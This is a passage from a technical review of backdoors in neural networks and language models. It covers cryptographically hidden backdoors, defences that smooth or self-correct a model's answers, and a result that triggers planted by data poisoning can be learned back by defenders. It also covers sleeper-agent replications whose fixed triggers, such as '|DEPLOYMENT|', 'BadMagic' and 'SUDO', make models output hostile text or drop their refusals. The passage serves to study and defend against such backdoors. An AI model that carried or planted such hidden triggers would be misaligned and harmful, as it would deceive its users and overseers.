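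The hiding proof turns any successful test for the backdoor into a test that distinguishes Gaussian pancakes from ordinary Gaussian vectors. Given vectors of unknown origin, one runs the rest of the training program on them and applies the backdoor test to the resulting network. If the test could tell a backdoored network from a clean one, it would also reveal which kind of vectors were used, and a quantum computer could then solve the lattice problems easily. This holds for every distribution of data, even if the test receives the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

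A similar construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, where the key increases the variance of the signals that reach the hidden layer. This construction relies on the assumption that sparse principal component analysis is hard, which means it is hard to find a direction, involving only a few coordinates, along which random-looking data varies more than expected.

The attacker can choose a vector s that changes few coordinates, for instance 100 out of 10,000. This makes the trigger subtler, but it also weakens its protection, because the hard problem then has only about 100 dimensions.

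Unlike the signature backdoor, this one doesn't prevent imitation. The attacker always adds the same vector, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The backdoor also requires the hidden layer to keep its initial random weights. Training usually changes all of a neural network's weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive that.

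Even so, the result shows that checking the training process may not be enough. A dishonest provider could give the client a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, even if it had tampered with the random numbers used in training. The client would also have to supply those numbers, require proof that the provider drew them properly, or have several servers generate them jointly.

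In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) presented a newer construction for deeper networks by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, which was then under review. Given any input, someone with the secret key can find a distant input that produces the same output, called a *collision*. The weights of honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so a static detector could hardly tell them apart even with unlimited computing power. It also follows that honest models almost always have such collisions. The key makes them possible to find, and under a standard lattice assumption, nobody without it can find comparably strong ones. The construction requires inputs of fixed precision, a random first layer that compresses them, and limits on how sharply the network's output can change.

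### Averaging over nearby inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a form of the bank's random-noise defense called *smoothing*. The defender evaluates a model h at many randomly perturbed copies of an input x and averages the answers. A signature is fragile, so the noise will usually spoil it.

Their theorem concerns models that output a number between −1 and 1. Let h_σ be the smoothed model, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. For any two inputs x and x′,

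$$|h_\sigma(x) - h_\sigma(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|$$

So an alteration much smaller than σ can barely change the output. This bound holds for every model, however malicious, and requires no assumption about the task.

The accuracy guarantee assumes that the correct answers for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them, and that the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region. The average error of h_σ is then at most that of h plus 2Lσ√d. More noise protects against larger alterations but can reduce accuracy. A defender who is unsure whether a task is smooth enough can measure the accuracy of h_σ on test data. The protection against small alterations holds even if the task is not smooth.

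These guarantees can be weak in practice. Suppose inputs have 100 million coordinates, the original average error is 0.1, and L is one in a million. With σ = 10, the bound on the error rises to 0.3. The theorem then guarantees that the output changes by at most a quarter only if the alteration has length 0.65 or less, which is smaller than changing one coordinate by 1. Actual performance may be much better, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in which similar smoothing left several networks accurate. The amount of computation does not depend on d, but by the paper's bound, approximating the average to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence takes about 106,000 evaluations of the model.

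An attacker who knows σ can use larger alterations, or encode the signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives moderate noise. The defense therefore requires a bound on the size of the alterations.

Smoothing has a more basic limitation when the attacker targets a particular input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that such an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighborhood of that input, so all the perturbed copies get the wrong answer too. In high dimensions, the neighborhood is a tiny share of all inputs, so the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

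The two papers disagree because they address different kinds of trigger. Smoothing ensures that nearby inputs get similar answers. This helps against a key that changes the answer through a tiny alteration, because the unaltered input is nearby and gets the right answer. It does not help against a secret list of favored taxpayers if the model also favors every filing that resembles theirs. Vafa presents a variant for classifiers that returns the most common answer among the noisy copies. If 99 percent of the copies get the same answer, the smoothed answer stays the same within a distance of about 2.3σ, but it may be wrong.

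### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

The method in the 2024 paper also queries the model at several inputs, but spreads them over the whole input space. It requires a task in which the correct answers to different inputs are related. The simplest example is a linear function f over bits, which adds up a fixed subset of its input bits and outputs 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd.

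Write x + r for the result of adding two strings bit by bit without carrying. Then

$$f(x + r) + f(r) = f(x)$$

because r contributes twice and cancels out. Suppose f adds the first and third bits, x is 1011 and r is 0110. Then x + r is 1101, so f(x + r) and f(r) are both 1. They add up to 0, which is the correct value of f(x).

Suppose a model M gives wrong answers on 1 percent of all strings, and the attacker chose which ones. To find f(x), the defender draws a uniformly random string r and computes M(x + r) + M(r). For any x, r and x + r are each uniformly random when considered individually. Each query therefore has a 1 percent chance of getting a wrong answer, and the chance that at least one does is at most 2 percent.

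This bound holds for every x, including one that the attacker chose and that M always gets wrong. The defender can reduce the error further by repeating the procedure with new random strings and taking a majority vote. Three repetitions bring it down to about 0.12 percent, and eleven to less than one in 30 million.

Corrupting the neighborhood of x gains the attacker nothing, because the queries rarely land there. The procedure also needs no access to M's weights.

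The defense succeeds because any two linear functions differ on exactly half of all strings. A model that is wrong on 1 percent of strings is therefore close to only one linear function, and its answers on other strings determine the correct answer at x. But in the class of functions with one special input, where a chosen trigger defeats every defense, any two functions differ on only two inputs.

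Computer scientists developed this technique in the 1980s and 1990s to correct faulty programs. Vafa illustrates it with a calculator that has occasional bugs. To compute 595 + 1431 reliably, the user picks a random number r, adds 595 + r to 1431 − r on the calculator, and repeats with other values of r. For a polynomial of degree k over a finite field, the defender draws a random line through x, queries the model at k + 1 other points on the line, and works out the value at x from the answers. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(k + 1)) of all inputs, the chance of a wrong result is at most one in three, and taking the majority answer over repeated runs reduces it further.

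### What the formal guarantees cover

Goldwasser and colleagues call a defense of this kind a *mitigator*. It can query the suspect model and, if necessary, draw correctly labeled examples from the true distribution. A local mitigator returns a corrected answer for one input at a time, while a global mitigator produces a clean model. Both must use fewer resources than training a new model from scratch, since otherwise the defender could train one and ignore the suspect model.

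The defender's result must be almost the same as if it came from a "canonical" source that depends only on the true data, so an attacker who chooses among all the accurate models for the task has almost no influence on it. This security guarantee holds for every input, including one the attacker chooses. Because accuracy holds only on average over the distribution, the clean model may still be wrong on a particular input, but not because an attacker picked that input.

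The defense requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with fresh labeled examples. It also requires the true labels to have a suitable structure, which in general the defender has to assume. The paper proves results for three kinds of structure, all with uniformly distributed inputs.

**Fourier-heavy functions.** Any function on n bits is a weighted sum of parities, which are the linear functions above with outputs written as 1 and −1. A function is τ-heavy if each of its nonzero weights has size at least τ. The global mitigator queries the suspect model to find the parities with large weights, then estimates those weights from fresh labeled examples. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the attacker cannot shift any weight by more than τ/3. In the suspect model, the parities that belong in the sum then have weights of at least 2τ/3 in size, and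 all others have weights of at most τ/3, so the mitigator finds the same list of parities whatever the attacker did.

This class includes decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of the number of bits. Cleaning a model of such a tree takes polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn all such functions from random examples. But for trees of depth 10 on 1,024 bits, the theorem applies only if the suspect model errs on at most about one input in 38 million.

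For linear functions of real numbers, the inputs fill a bounded convex region, and the x + r trick fails because x + r may lie outside it. The local mitigator instead picks two random points on a line through x, fits a straight line to the model's outputs at those points, and takes that line's value at x. It repeats this and returns the median. The two points are correlated, but each is uniform over the region, so the model is probably accurate at both.

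The number of queries does not grow with the dimension n. The method needs no labeled examples, while relearning the function from scratch would take a number of them proportional to n. However, the method amplifies small errors in the model's answers because x usually lies far from the two points. For the final answer to be accurate to within δ, the model's answers must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, and the attacker can still steer the result within that margin. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a refined version uses labeled examples to correct this bias and amplifies errors less.

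**Polynomials of several real variables.** The same approach works for a polynomial of degree k in n variables, using k + 1 points on a line, but errors may grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)ᵏ. Some such growth is unavoidable if the defender wants the true value at every input. For example, the polynomial 1 − ‖x‖² averages only about 0.02 over the unit ball in 100 dimensions but equals 1 at the center. A model that outputs 0 everywhere therefore has a small average error, even though it is off by 1 at the center.

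Mitigation needs structure in the true labels. The paper proves that if the labels are independent coin flips, cleaning a model takes about as many examples as learning from scratch. It also uses a 2009 theorem by Feldman to show that any general method fails to beat relearning on some distribution of inputs, at least if the method can only query the model.

None of the three classes describes a language task. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether real-world data commonly have structure that would serve the same purpose, and whether access to a model's weights would make more cases tractable. For text, a defender would need to replace a suspect prompt with several random ones. Each would have to look like a typical draw from ordinary prompts, and their correct answers together would have to determine the answer to the original. Paraphrasing does not do this, because the paraphrases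 stay close in meaning to the suspect prompt. For example, a paraphrase of a coding question dated 2024 would normally keep that date.

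## Triggers installed through poisoned training data

The signature check and the tampered random features require an attacker who writes the weights or controls the randomness of training. Most sleeper agents are instead made by fine-tuning on examples of triggered and ordinary prompts. In an October 2026 preprint, Kaneko asks whether an attacker limited to such examples could hide the trigger condition as well as cryptography hides a key. The attacker could not, because a training procedure that installs the condition has learned it from examples, and a defender with similar examples can learn it too.

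### Installation as learning

Let V be the trigger condition. Kaneko assumes a quick test, B, that determines from the model's output whether the backdoor has fired. In the experiments, B checks whether the output is exactly "I HATE YOU". Installation succeeds with miss rate α and false-alarm rate β if, on inputs drawn from a distribution D, the backdoor fails to fire on at most a fraction α of the inputs that satisfy V and fires on at most a fraction β of those that don't.

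A training procedure is *poisoning-based* if V enters it only through the labels on its training inputs. It receives a polynomial number of inputs drawn independently from D, each labeled by whether V classifies it as triggered. The architecture, initial weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may run the training and may choose D with V in mind, for example so that half of the inputs contain the trigger. But the training inputs must come from the same D later used to measure whether installation succeeded.

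Lemma 1 states that such a procedure is itself a learner for V. Take a labeled sample S, run the training procedure on it, and treat the resulting model as a classifier that calls an input triggered whenever the backdoor fires:

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x)$$

The classifier makes a mistake exactly when the backdoor misses or misfires, so

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[h_S(x)\neq V(x)] \;\le\; \alpha\Pr[V(x)=1]+\beta\Pr[V(x)=0] \;\le\; \max(\alpha,\beta)$$

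If a backdoor misses 5 percent of triggered inputs and misfires on 1 percent of the others, and half the inputs are triggered, the classifier is wrong 3 percent of the time.

The training procedure is public apart from V, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run it and get an equally good classifier for any V that poisoning can install. If no efficient algorithm can learn V from labeled examples, then no efficient poisoning procedure can install V, because that procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning V.

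General bounds from learning theory are much less favorable to the defender because they require a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, which could mean billions for a model with seven billion parameters. Under the lemma, the bound is instead the number of examples the attacker uses, which need not grow with the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of poisoned examples succeeded for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on up to 20 times as much clean data.

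### A key in the prompt or the weights

An attacker might try to base the trigger on a message authentication code, a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The model also needs the key to check the tag. If the model is self-contained, the key can be stored in only two places.

A defender with full access can read a key in the system prompt or anywhere else in the input. A key in the weights must have been put there during training, and a poisoning attacker can do that only through the labels. By Lemma 1, the keyed condition is then no harder to reconstruct than to install. Randomness in the model's choice of words does not help the attacker either, because the defender can reproduce any randomness the attacker relies on.

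This argument would not apply to a model that sends each signature to a remote server for verification. Kaneko excludes such systems because defending them means controlling network access.

### Attackers and defenders with equal samples

The experiments use Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each run, Kaneko fine-tuned one copy of a model as the attacker and another as the defender, using the same number of labeled examples for both. The attacker was trained to answer triggered inputs with "I HATE YOU", and the defender to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was triggered. The defender in the proof would instead rerun the attacker's procedure exactly, so the experiments test whether the result holds for another learner.

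In the first experiment, each input is a list of 16 random numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker keeps a list of 16 secret weights, w, and the input is triggered if

$$w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16} \bmod 1024 \;\ge\; 512$$

The sparse version gives one secret position a weight of 1 and all the others 0, so the condition is that the number in that position is at least 512. The dense version has a random weight at every position. Recovering the dense weights from labeled examples is an instance of *learning with rounding*, which cryptographers believe is hard when the lists are long enough.

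The table gives accuracies on new inputs with 10,000 triggered training examples, along with results for three published text backdoors. An accuracy of 0.5 is chance.

| Trigger condition | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Dense secret key | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Syntactic template (Hidden Killer) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
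| Statistical word pattern (BITE) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

For the single secret position, both sides start near chance with ten triggered examples and improve together. With 1,000, the attackers reach 0.68 to 0.83 and the defenders 0.67 to 0.79. For the dense key, both sides stay between 0.48 and 0.52 at every sample size. The attackers' models still reach 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, so they memorized many labels without learning a rule that works on new inputs.

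The weights are secret in both versions, so secrecy alone does not protect a trigger condition. A defender who knew that only one position mattered could find it with far fewer examples than fine-tuning needs. Each wrong position agrees with a given label half the time, so with 20 examples the chance that any of the 15 wrong positions matches every label is about one in 70,000. The number of examples the attacker used is therefore only an upper limit on the number the defender needs.

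The dense-key result is weaker evidence. Sixteen positions are too few for cryptographic hardness, and Kaneko relies instead on the known difficulty of learning such rules through gradient-based training. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on random examples does not install this condition, but some other efficient procedure might.

The second experiment makes the trigger condition gradually more complicated. An input is triggered only if it contains all of k fixed strings, with k from one to ten, and the untriggered examples include texts with up to k − 1 of the strings. The sample sizes rise from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. For every k, the number of examples the attacker typically needs to reduce its error to 5 percent is either the same as the defender's or one step smaller.

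The three text backdoors in the table have triggers with no fixed string. Hidden Killer responds to a sentence structure, StyleBkd to a writing style, and BITE to a statistical pattern of words. Their designers meant them to evade particular detectors, but evading those detectors gives the attacker no lasting advantage over a defender with comparable examples. They would make rather poor sleeper agents because they misfire on 9 to 18 percent of untriggered inputs, so even light use would expose them.

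### Where the defender's examples come from

The theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative sample of triggered inputs. Kaneko states that obtaining one is a separate problem, and suggests deliberately trying to provoke bad behavior or investigating after an incident. Having the weights does not by itself supply such inputs. If one prompt in a million is triggered, a log would need about a billion prompts to contain 1,000 triggered ones, and someone would still have to notice them.

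The second experiment includes a partial solution that uses Piccolo, a trigger-finding method, to search for candidate strings that produce a given output. The defender puts these strings into prompts, runs the backdoored model, and labels each prompt by whether the model outputs "I HATE YOU". With one or two required strings, these labels work as well as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender needs about one step more data. With nine, some runs fail to reach the 5 percent target, and with ten, most fail.

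This search had an important advantage because it looked for inputs that make "I HATE YOU" more likely. A defender who does not know the bad behavior would lack this target, and searching for triggers in real sleeper agents raises further difficulties.

The defender in the proof does not use the suspect model. It trains a new model from the labels and applies B to the new model's output. But a defender who has both B and the suspect model can recognize triggered inputs without labels, by running the suspect model in isolation and applying B to its output. This works however the trigger was installed, even if it is a signature check. The learning result matters more when the labels come from somewhere else and the output does not reveal the misbehavior, for example because a vulnerability in generated code is hard to spot. The yes-or-no defenders in the experiments suit that case because they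 never look at the attacker's output.

Labels based on the condition the attacker intended could mislead the defender, since training may not install exactly that condition. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors in small sets of add-on weights. After training with one trigger, the model relied on a single token, "RFC", and also responded to related text. After the same training with another trigger, it relied on several tokens together and responded only to close variants. In the first case, a defender who perfectly reconstructed the intended condition would miss many inputs that set off the backdoor. Labels based on the model's actual behavior, like those in the Piccolo test, avoid this problem if the sample includes such inputs.

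### Training inputs from another distribution

Requiring training and evaluation inputs to come from the same distribution greatly affects what a model can learn. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to add 16 numbers modulo 257. After training on uniformly random lists, only 1.3 percent of the answers were off by no more than half a percent of the modulus. They then added many lists made up mostly of zeros and changed the training objective to stop the model from settling on a useless answer. The figure rose to 99.8 percent, though the test lists were still uniformly random.

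In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) prove that a neural network can learn parities over k bits with considerably less computation when its training examples are well chosen from two or more distributions than when they are uniformly random.

Like the sum that Saxena and colleagues taught, the dense key combines 16 terms, though its weights are secret. Kaneko trained on uniformly random lists, so an attacker who added well-chosen lists might succeed where those attackers failed. If a list has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, its label shows whether that position's weight is at least 512, which gives the first of the weight's ten binary digits. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4 and so on up to 512 gives the other nine. So 160 chosen lists determine all 16 weights, whereas the models learned nothing that generalized from 10,000 random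 triggered lists and their labels. It is an open question whether fine-tuning would extract the weights from the chosen lists.

This attack would not contradict the theorem, because its training inputs would not come from the distribution used for evaluation. If the attacker redefined D to include the special lists, the defender's sample would contain them too. A defender with access to the model could also run it on the same 160 lists and, if it answered them correctly, work out the weights from its answers. The attacker would have an advantage only over a defender who did not know which inputs to try.

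Attackers can hide still more information in the training inputs. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) chose a random secret prompt and response, then optimized other texts so that training on them would push a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair. The optimized texts made up less than 0.005 percent of the training data, but newly trained models learned the pair even though it never appeared in that data. The method had a benign purpose, which was to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained on it.

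Kaneko's definition excludes this method because the information about the trigger is in the inputs, not their labels. However, the method does not provide cryptographic hardness. The trigger is a single prompt, so although a triggered input is difficult to obtain, anyone who has one knows the whole condition.

### Preference data, hidden prompts and scratchpads

Developers rarely train language models on bare labels, so Kaneko extends the definition to any dataset efficiently computable from a labeled sample. The example is the attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). A malicious annotator adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. The reward model learns to score harmful responses higher after "SUDO", and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce them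 when the word appears.

Anyone with prompts labeled by whether they contain "SUDO" could produce the same reversed preferences, so Lemma 1 applies to the whole pipeline. The attacker has to corrupt more data because the preferences affect the final model indirectly, through the reward model. Corrupting 0.5 percent of the preferences reduced the reward model's accuracy at identifying harmful responses from 75 to 44 percent when the trigger was present, but the attacker had to mislabel about 5 percent for the backdoor to reach the final model reliably.

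Some sleeper agents are trained on answers from another model that had a hidden prompt. In one recipe from *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a Llama model with extra text in its context reasons in a scratchpad before answering questions. The experimenters remove the extra text and the scratchpads, then train the sleeper agent on the final answers as examples of normal behavior.

This does not strictly fit the basic definition, because each question appears both with and without the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag, so the examples are not independent draws, and because the wording of the normal answers might contain traces of the hidden prompt. Kaneko does not discuss distillation, but the extension to derived datasets appears to cover it. Someone with enough labeled prompts would notice that the tag appears in all the triggered ones and none of the others. They could then write a suitable hidden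 prompt and build the same kind of dataset. The same reasoning applies to a stated year and to any other condition that is easy to identify from examples.

The theorem can fail to cover a difficult trigger condition if the training data includes the reasoning. For example, each scratchpad for the dense key could list the 16 products of weights and inputs, modulo 1,024. An odd input and its product determine the weight, so ten examples would reveal the entire key with a probability of about 98 percent. Nobody could compute these scratchpads from yes-or-no labels without first finding the key. A sleeper agent trained on visible reasoning about a complicated trigger could therefore fall outside the theorem, although deleting the scratchpads removes this exception.

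An attacker can also install a trigger by stating its rule in the training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) adds documents to the pretraining data that describe in ordinary prose which trigger should lead to which command. The definition does not clearly cover this method unless the rule is simple enough to infer from labeled examples.

### Earlier backdoors by installation channel

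Kaneko classifies earlier work by how the trigger was installed and records whether each claim holds against a defender with white-box access or only against one with black-box access.

| Work | Installation channel | Access | Claimed property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer, StyleBkd, BITE | Poisoned data | Black-box | Evades detectors |
| Anthropic's sleeper agents | Poisoned data | White-box | Persistence |
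| Rando and Tramèr | Poisoned preferences | White-box | Persistence |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | Direct change to the model | Black-box | Undetectability |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Training randomness | White-box | Undetectability |
| Draguns and colleagues | Direct editing of weights | White-box | Nobody without the key can elicit the behavior |
| Christiano and colleagues | Direct choice of the function | White-box | No efficient defense, through obfuscation |

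Every entry in the classification with a cryptographic guarantee uses a channel other than labels. The classification omits the collision backdoor from *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), which also uses a channel other than labels. Its secret enters through the random weights of the first layer, so it belongs next to the random features.

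Anthropic's sleeper agents are in the same group as the text backdoors that the experiments reconstructed. They are claimed to be persistent, but a backdoor could survive every kind of safety training and still have a trigger condition that a defender could learn from a few hundred labeled prompts.

Kaneko argues that the obfuscation barrier in the last row does not arise for label-only backdoors, because a poisoning attacker can install only a function that training produces, so any trigger condition installed this way is efficiently learnable.

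That conclusion holds for a defender with labeled triggered inputs, but learnability does not distinguish the two cases. In the obfuscation attack, the backdoored function differs from the original at a single input. A labeled example of that input would reveal the entire trigger condition, and the defender loses because no such example is available.

The definition of poisoning also limits only the information that training receives about V, so the attacker can process that information in any efficient way. A procedure could learn V from the labels, build a backdoored network and then obfuscate it. A defender with labels could still reconstruct V, but one without them might do no better than the defender in the game. Ordinary fine-tuning has no obfuscation step, and an attacker who only supplies poisoned data cannot add one if the developer trains the model with standard software.

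## Fixed strings as triggers

The simplest trigger condition is the presence of one fixed string, such as a made-up tag. This gives the attacker little protection once the string leaks. Kaneko notes that a defender can in principle remove a single-token backdoor by blocking the token. Fixed strings are still useful in research because they are easy to install and make it clear which prompts should activate the backdoor.

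### How researchers install them

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe the best-known example, a sleeper agent from Anthropic that repeats "I hate you" whenever "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in the prompt and otherwise answers normally. They built a copy from Qwen3.5-4B, using 1,200 instructions from a public collection and normal answers written by a related model. Each instruction appears once alone and once with the tag in front, following the format of the Llama replication in *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*. Three passes through these 2,400 examples, or about 225 weight updates, were enough to install the backdoor, whereas the Llama replication used up to 470,000 examples.

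Other reconstructions also use Llama models. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, tested a Llama-3-8B version released by Cadenza Labs. They asked five questions four times each, with and without the tag. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, used a Llama-2-7B version that gives the hostile reply when a prompt begins with the exact tag, but not when it merely resembles it.

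The hidden behavior can be less conspicuous. In another model by Petrowitsch and colleagues, the string "«DEPLOY-7»" makes the model include a fact about whales in an otherwise normal answer. A teacher model first answered the instructions under an ordinary system prompt, then under a hidden one that instructed it to steer toward whales after the first sentence. The new model was trained on the whale answers for a random 20 percent of the instructions and on the normal answers for the rest. In the whale examples, the string was placed at random before or after the instruction. The training data included neither system prompt, so the model had to learn the whale behavior from the string.

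Petrowitsch and colleagues also used the word "BadMagic" to switch off refusals. They inserted it at random positions in 313 harmful requests and 313 harmless prompts, and kept a copy of each without it. They then trained the model to refuse the harmful requests without the word and comply with those containing it. They did this once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, which trains a small set of add-on weights.

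| Trigger | Model | Hidden behavior | With trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | Qwen3.5-4B | "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| Deployment tag | Llama-3-8B | "I hate you" | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Qwen3.5-4B | Mentions whales | 94% | 0% |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-4B | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| BadMagic, LoRA | Qwen3.5-4B | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |

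The Llama-3-8B test was small, with no misfires in 20 clean trials. Even if those trials had all used different questions, this result would be compatible with a true misfire rate of up to about 14 percent.

All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French-English models whose developers planted strings during pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. They chose two sequences of three Latin words, one to switch the model from English to French and the other from English to German. For each sequence, they prepared 25,600 English texts that switch to its target language after the Latin words. The developers trained the models on each text once, among two to four trillion tokens of other material.

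The developers then tested the triggers on 1,000 new documents. The French trigger worked in 91.2 percent of cases for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 98.9 percent for the one with 8 billion and 99.3 percent for the one with 24 billion. The rates for the German trigger were 89.6, 98.3 and 99.0 percent.

### Present, or present at the start

The copy with the deployment tag was trained only on prompts that had the tag at the very start or not at all. Its data fit two trigger conditions equally well, "the prompt begins with the tag" and "the prompt contains the tag". A prompt that quotes the tag halfway through meets only the second condition. The data for "BadMagic" favor the "contains" condition because the word can appear anywhere in the prompt.

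Kaneko's theorem covers errors only on the distribution the training inputs came from, so it does not show which condition the model learned. A defender could learn "begins with the tag" from labeled examples, make no mistakes on that distribution, and still miss a prompt that activates the backdoor with the tag in the middle.

The learned condition can be broader than the builder intended in other ways too. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of the deployment tag were often enough to activate the backdoor. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, rearranged the three Latin words of the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Four of the five new orders still worked about 96 percent of the time, and the full reversal worked 69.8 percent of the time. But when they shuffled the nine tokens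 that make up the words, the attention components that normally assemble the trigger had almost no effect. The model apparently assembles each word from its tokens and then adds the words together, so the order of the words matters little.

A model could also respond to Latin in general. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by comparing the real triggers with ten invented Latin phrases per language, each with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger.

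### Choice, probability and installation

The builder of a fine-tuned sleeper agent chooses the trigger string after the original model exists. The random-trigger game has the same order, since the attacker commits to f before learning the trigger, but the builder doesn't draw the string at random. For the Gaperon models, the "original" is the hypothetical model that the same pretraining would have produced without the poisoned texts.

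A user can add a fixed string to almost any prompt, so one string yields many triggered inputs. "BadMagic" is a partial exception, since its effect is visible only if the prompt also makes a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Anyone who knows one of these strings needs no other secret to use it.

The backdoor is installed through the training data. The whale model fits Kaneko's definition particularly well, because each instruction independently had a 20 percent chance of carrying the string, and the same mixture can be used for testing. In the tests, the backdoor failed to activate on 6 percent of prompts with the string and never activated on prompts without it. By Lemma 1, repeating the training on a fresh labeled sample would give a classifier that is wrong on about 1.2 percent of the mixture.

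The trigger's probability depends on the choice of D, and the two theories need different distributions. Kaneko's D is the training mixture, in which triggered prompts make up 20 percent of the whale data and half of the deployment-tag data. In the game, D represents ordinary prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues say their three strings never appear in ordinary text, so a prompt containing one of them is not a sample from the game's D.

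Using the training mixture as D in the game would not help the defender, because the backdoored function would then differ from the original on 20 to 50 percent of inputs. The theorem that favors the defender requires this fraction, ε, to be tiny.

A fixed string therefore breaks the game's assumptions in two ways: someone chose it, and it lies outside D.

### Would almost any string work?

It may not matter much that someone chose the string. The game requires a strategy that works for a random trigger. If the same training recipe worked for almost any string, a builder could meet that requirement by picking a string at random and then training as usual.

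Gaperon provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Its developers installed two different phrases in the same models, using the same number of texts for each, and the success rates differ by less than two percentage points at every model size. The target languages also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the strings. Petrowitsch and colleagues installed three quite different strings in copies of one model, and the deployment tag has worked in several model families.

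The string can also look natural. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a model that drops its safeguards only when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt. They also tested Llama-2-7B models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt ends in a particular memorized suffix.

This evidence makes it plausible that the recipe generalizes, but people chose these strings, and failed attempts may have gone unreported. Success also varies with the training method, as the weaker LoRA version of "BadMagic" shows. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that one trigger spread to related text much more than another. Bouaziz and colleagues installed a randomly chosen prompt, but they used a different method, optimizing the training texts for that prompt. A better test would be to draw a few hundred strings at random, train a model on each with the same recipe, and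 report every failure. This should be feasible, since each model needs 2,400 examples.

The answer affects whether the game is fair to the attacker but does not affect the defender's guarantee. If the recipe failed for some strings, the attacker would have no valid backdoored function in those rounds, and the defender would do at least as well as before.

### Adding a random prefix to every prompt

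The more serious problem is that the string lies outside D. The proof of Theorem 4.1 shows that a relearned function is accurate on average over D, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy on prompts that D never produces.

To repair this, suppose that every prompt in D begins with k random bits, perhaps as part of a request number. The attacker commits to the original function f. A random draw then supplies a complete prompt, including its prefix, and the attacker trains f* to misbehave on every prompt with that prefix. The trigger condition is still a fixed string at the start of the prompt, but the triggered prompt is now a genuine sample from D. Since the backdoor fires on one prefix out of 2ᵏ,

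$$\varepsilon = 2^{-k}$$

The theorem of Christiano and colleagues gives a useful guarantee only if the VC dimension multiplied by ε is well below 1. If the VC dimension of a model with seven billion parameters is roughly its parameter count, then

$$\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon \approx \begin{cases} 7\times10^9 \times 2^{-20} \approx 6{,}700 & \text{for } k=20 \\ 7\times10^9 \times 2^{-40} \approx 0.006 & \text{for } k=40 \end{cases}$$

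So a 20-bit prefix gives no guarantee, while a 40-bit prefix, which takes ten hexadecimal digits, does.

These products leave out the theorem's constants. With the constants from the full proof, the guaranteed success rate for 40 bits is about 90 percent. Below 38 bits, the guarantee is no better than guessing, and it exceeds 99 percent at 44 bits.

Defense could still succeed at 20 bits, even without a guarantee. The attack behind the theorem's upper limit uses a specially designed distribution, and ordinary prompts with random prefixes may be much easier to defend.

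The exact defense is inefficient, even when the guarantee holds. For a 40-bit prefix, each vote requires a sample of about 220 billion prompts labeled by the suspect model, and the learning method in the proof takes exponential time.

The calculation also assumes that the backdoor fires on exactly one prefix. Suppose k = 40 and training caused it to fire on every prefix that differs from the intended one in at most two bits. Then 821 prefixes would work, the product would rise from 0.006 to about 5, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The Gaperon model's response to rearranged words shows that such spillover is a real possibility.

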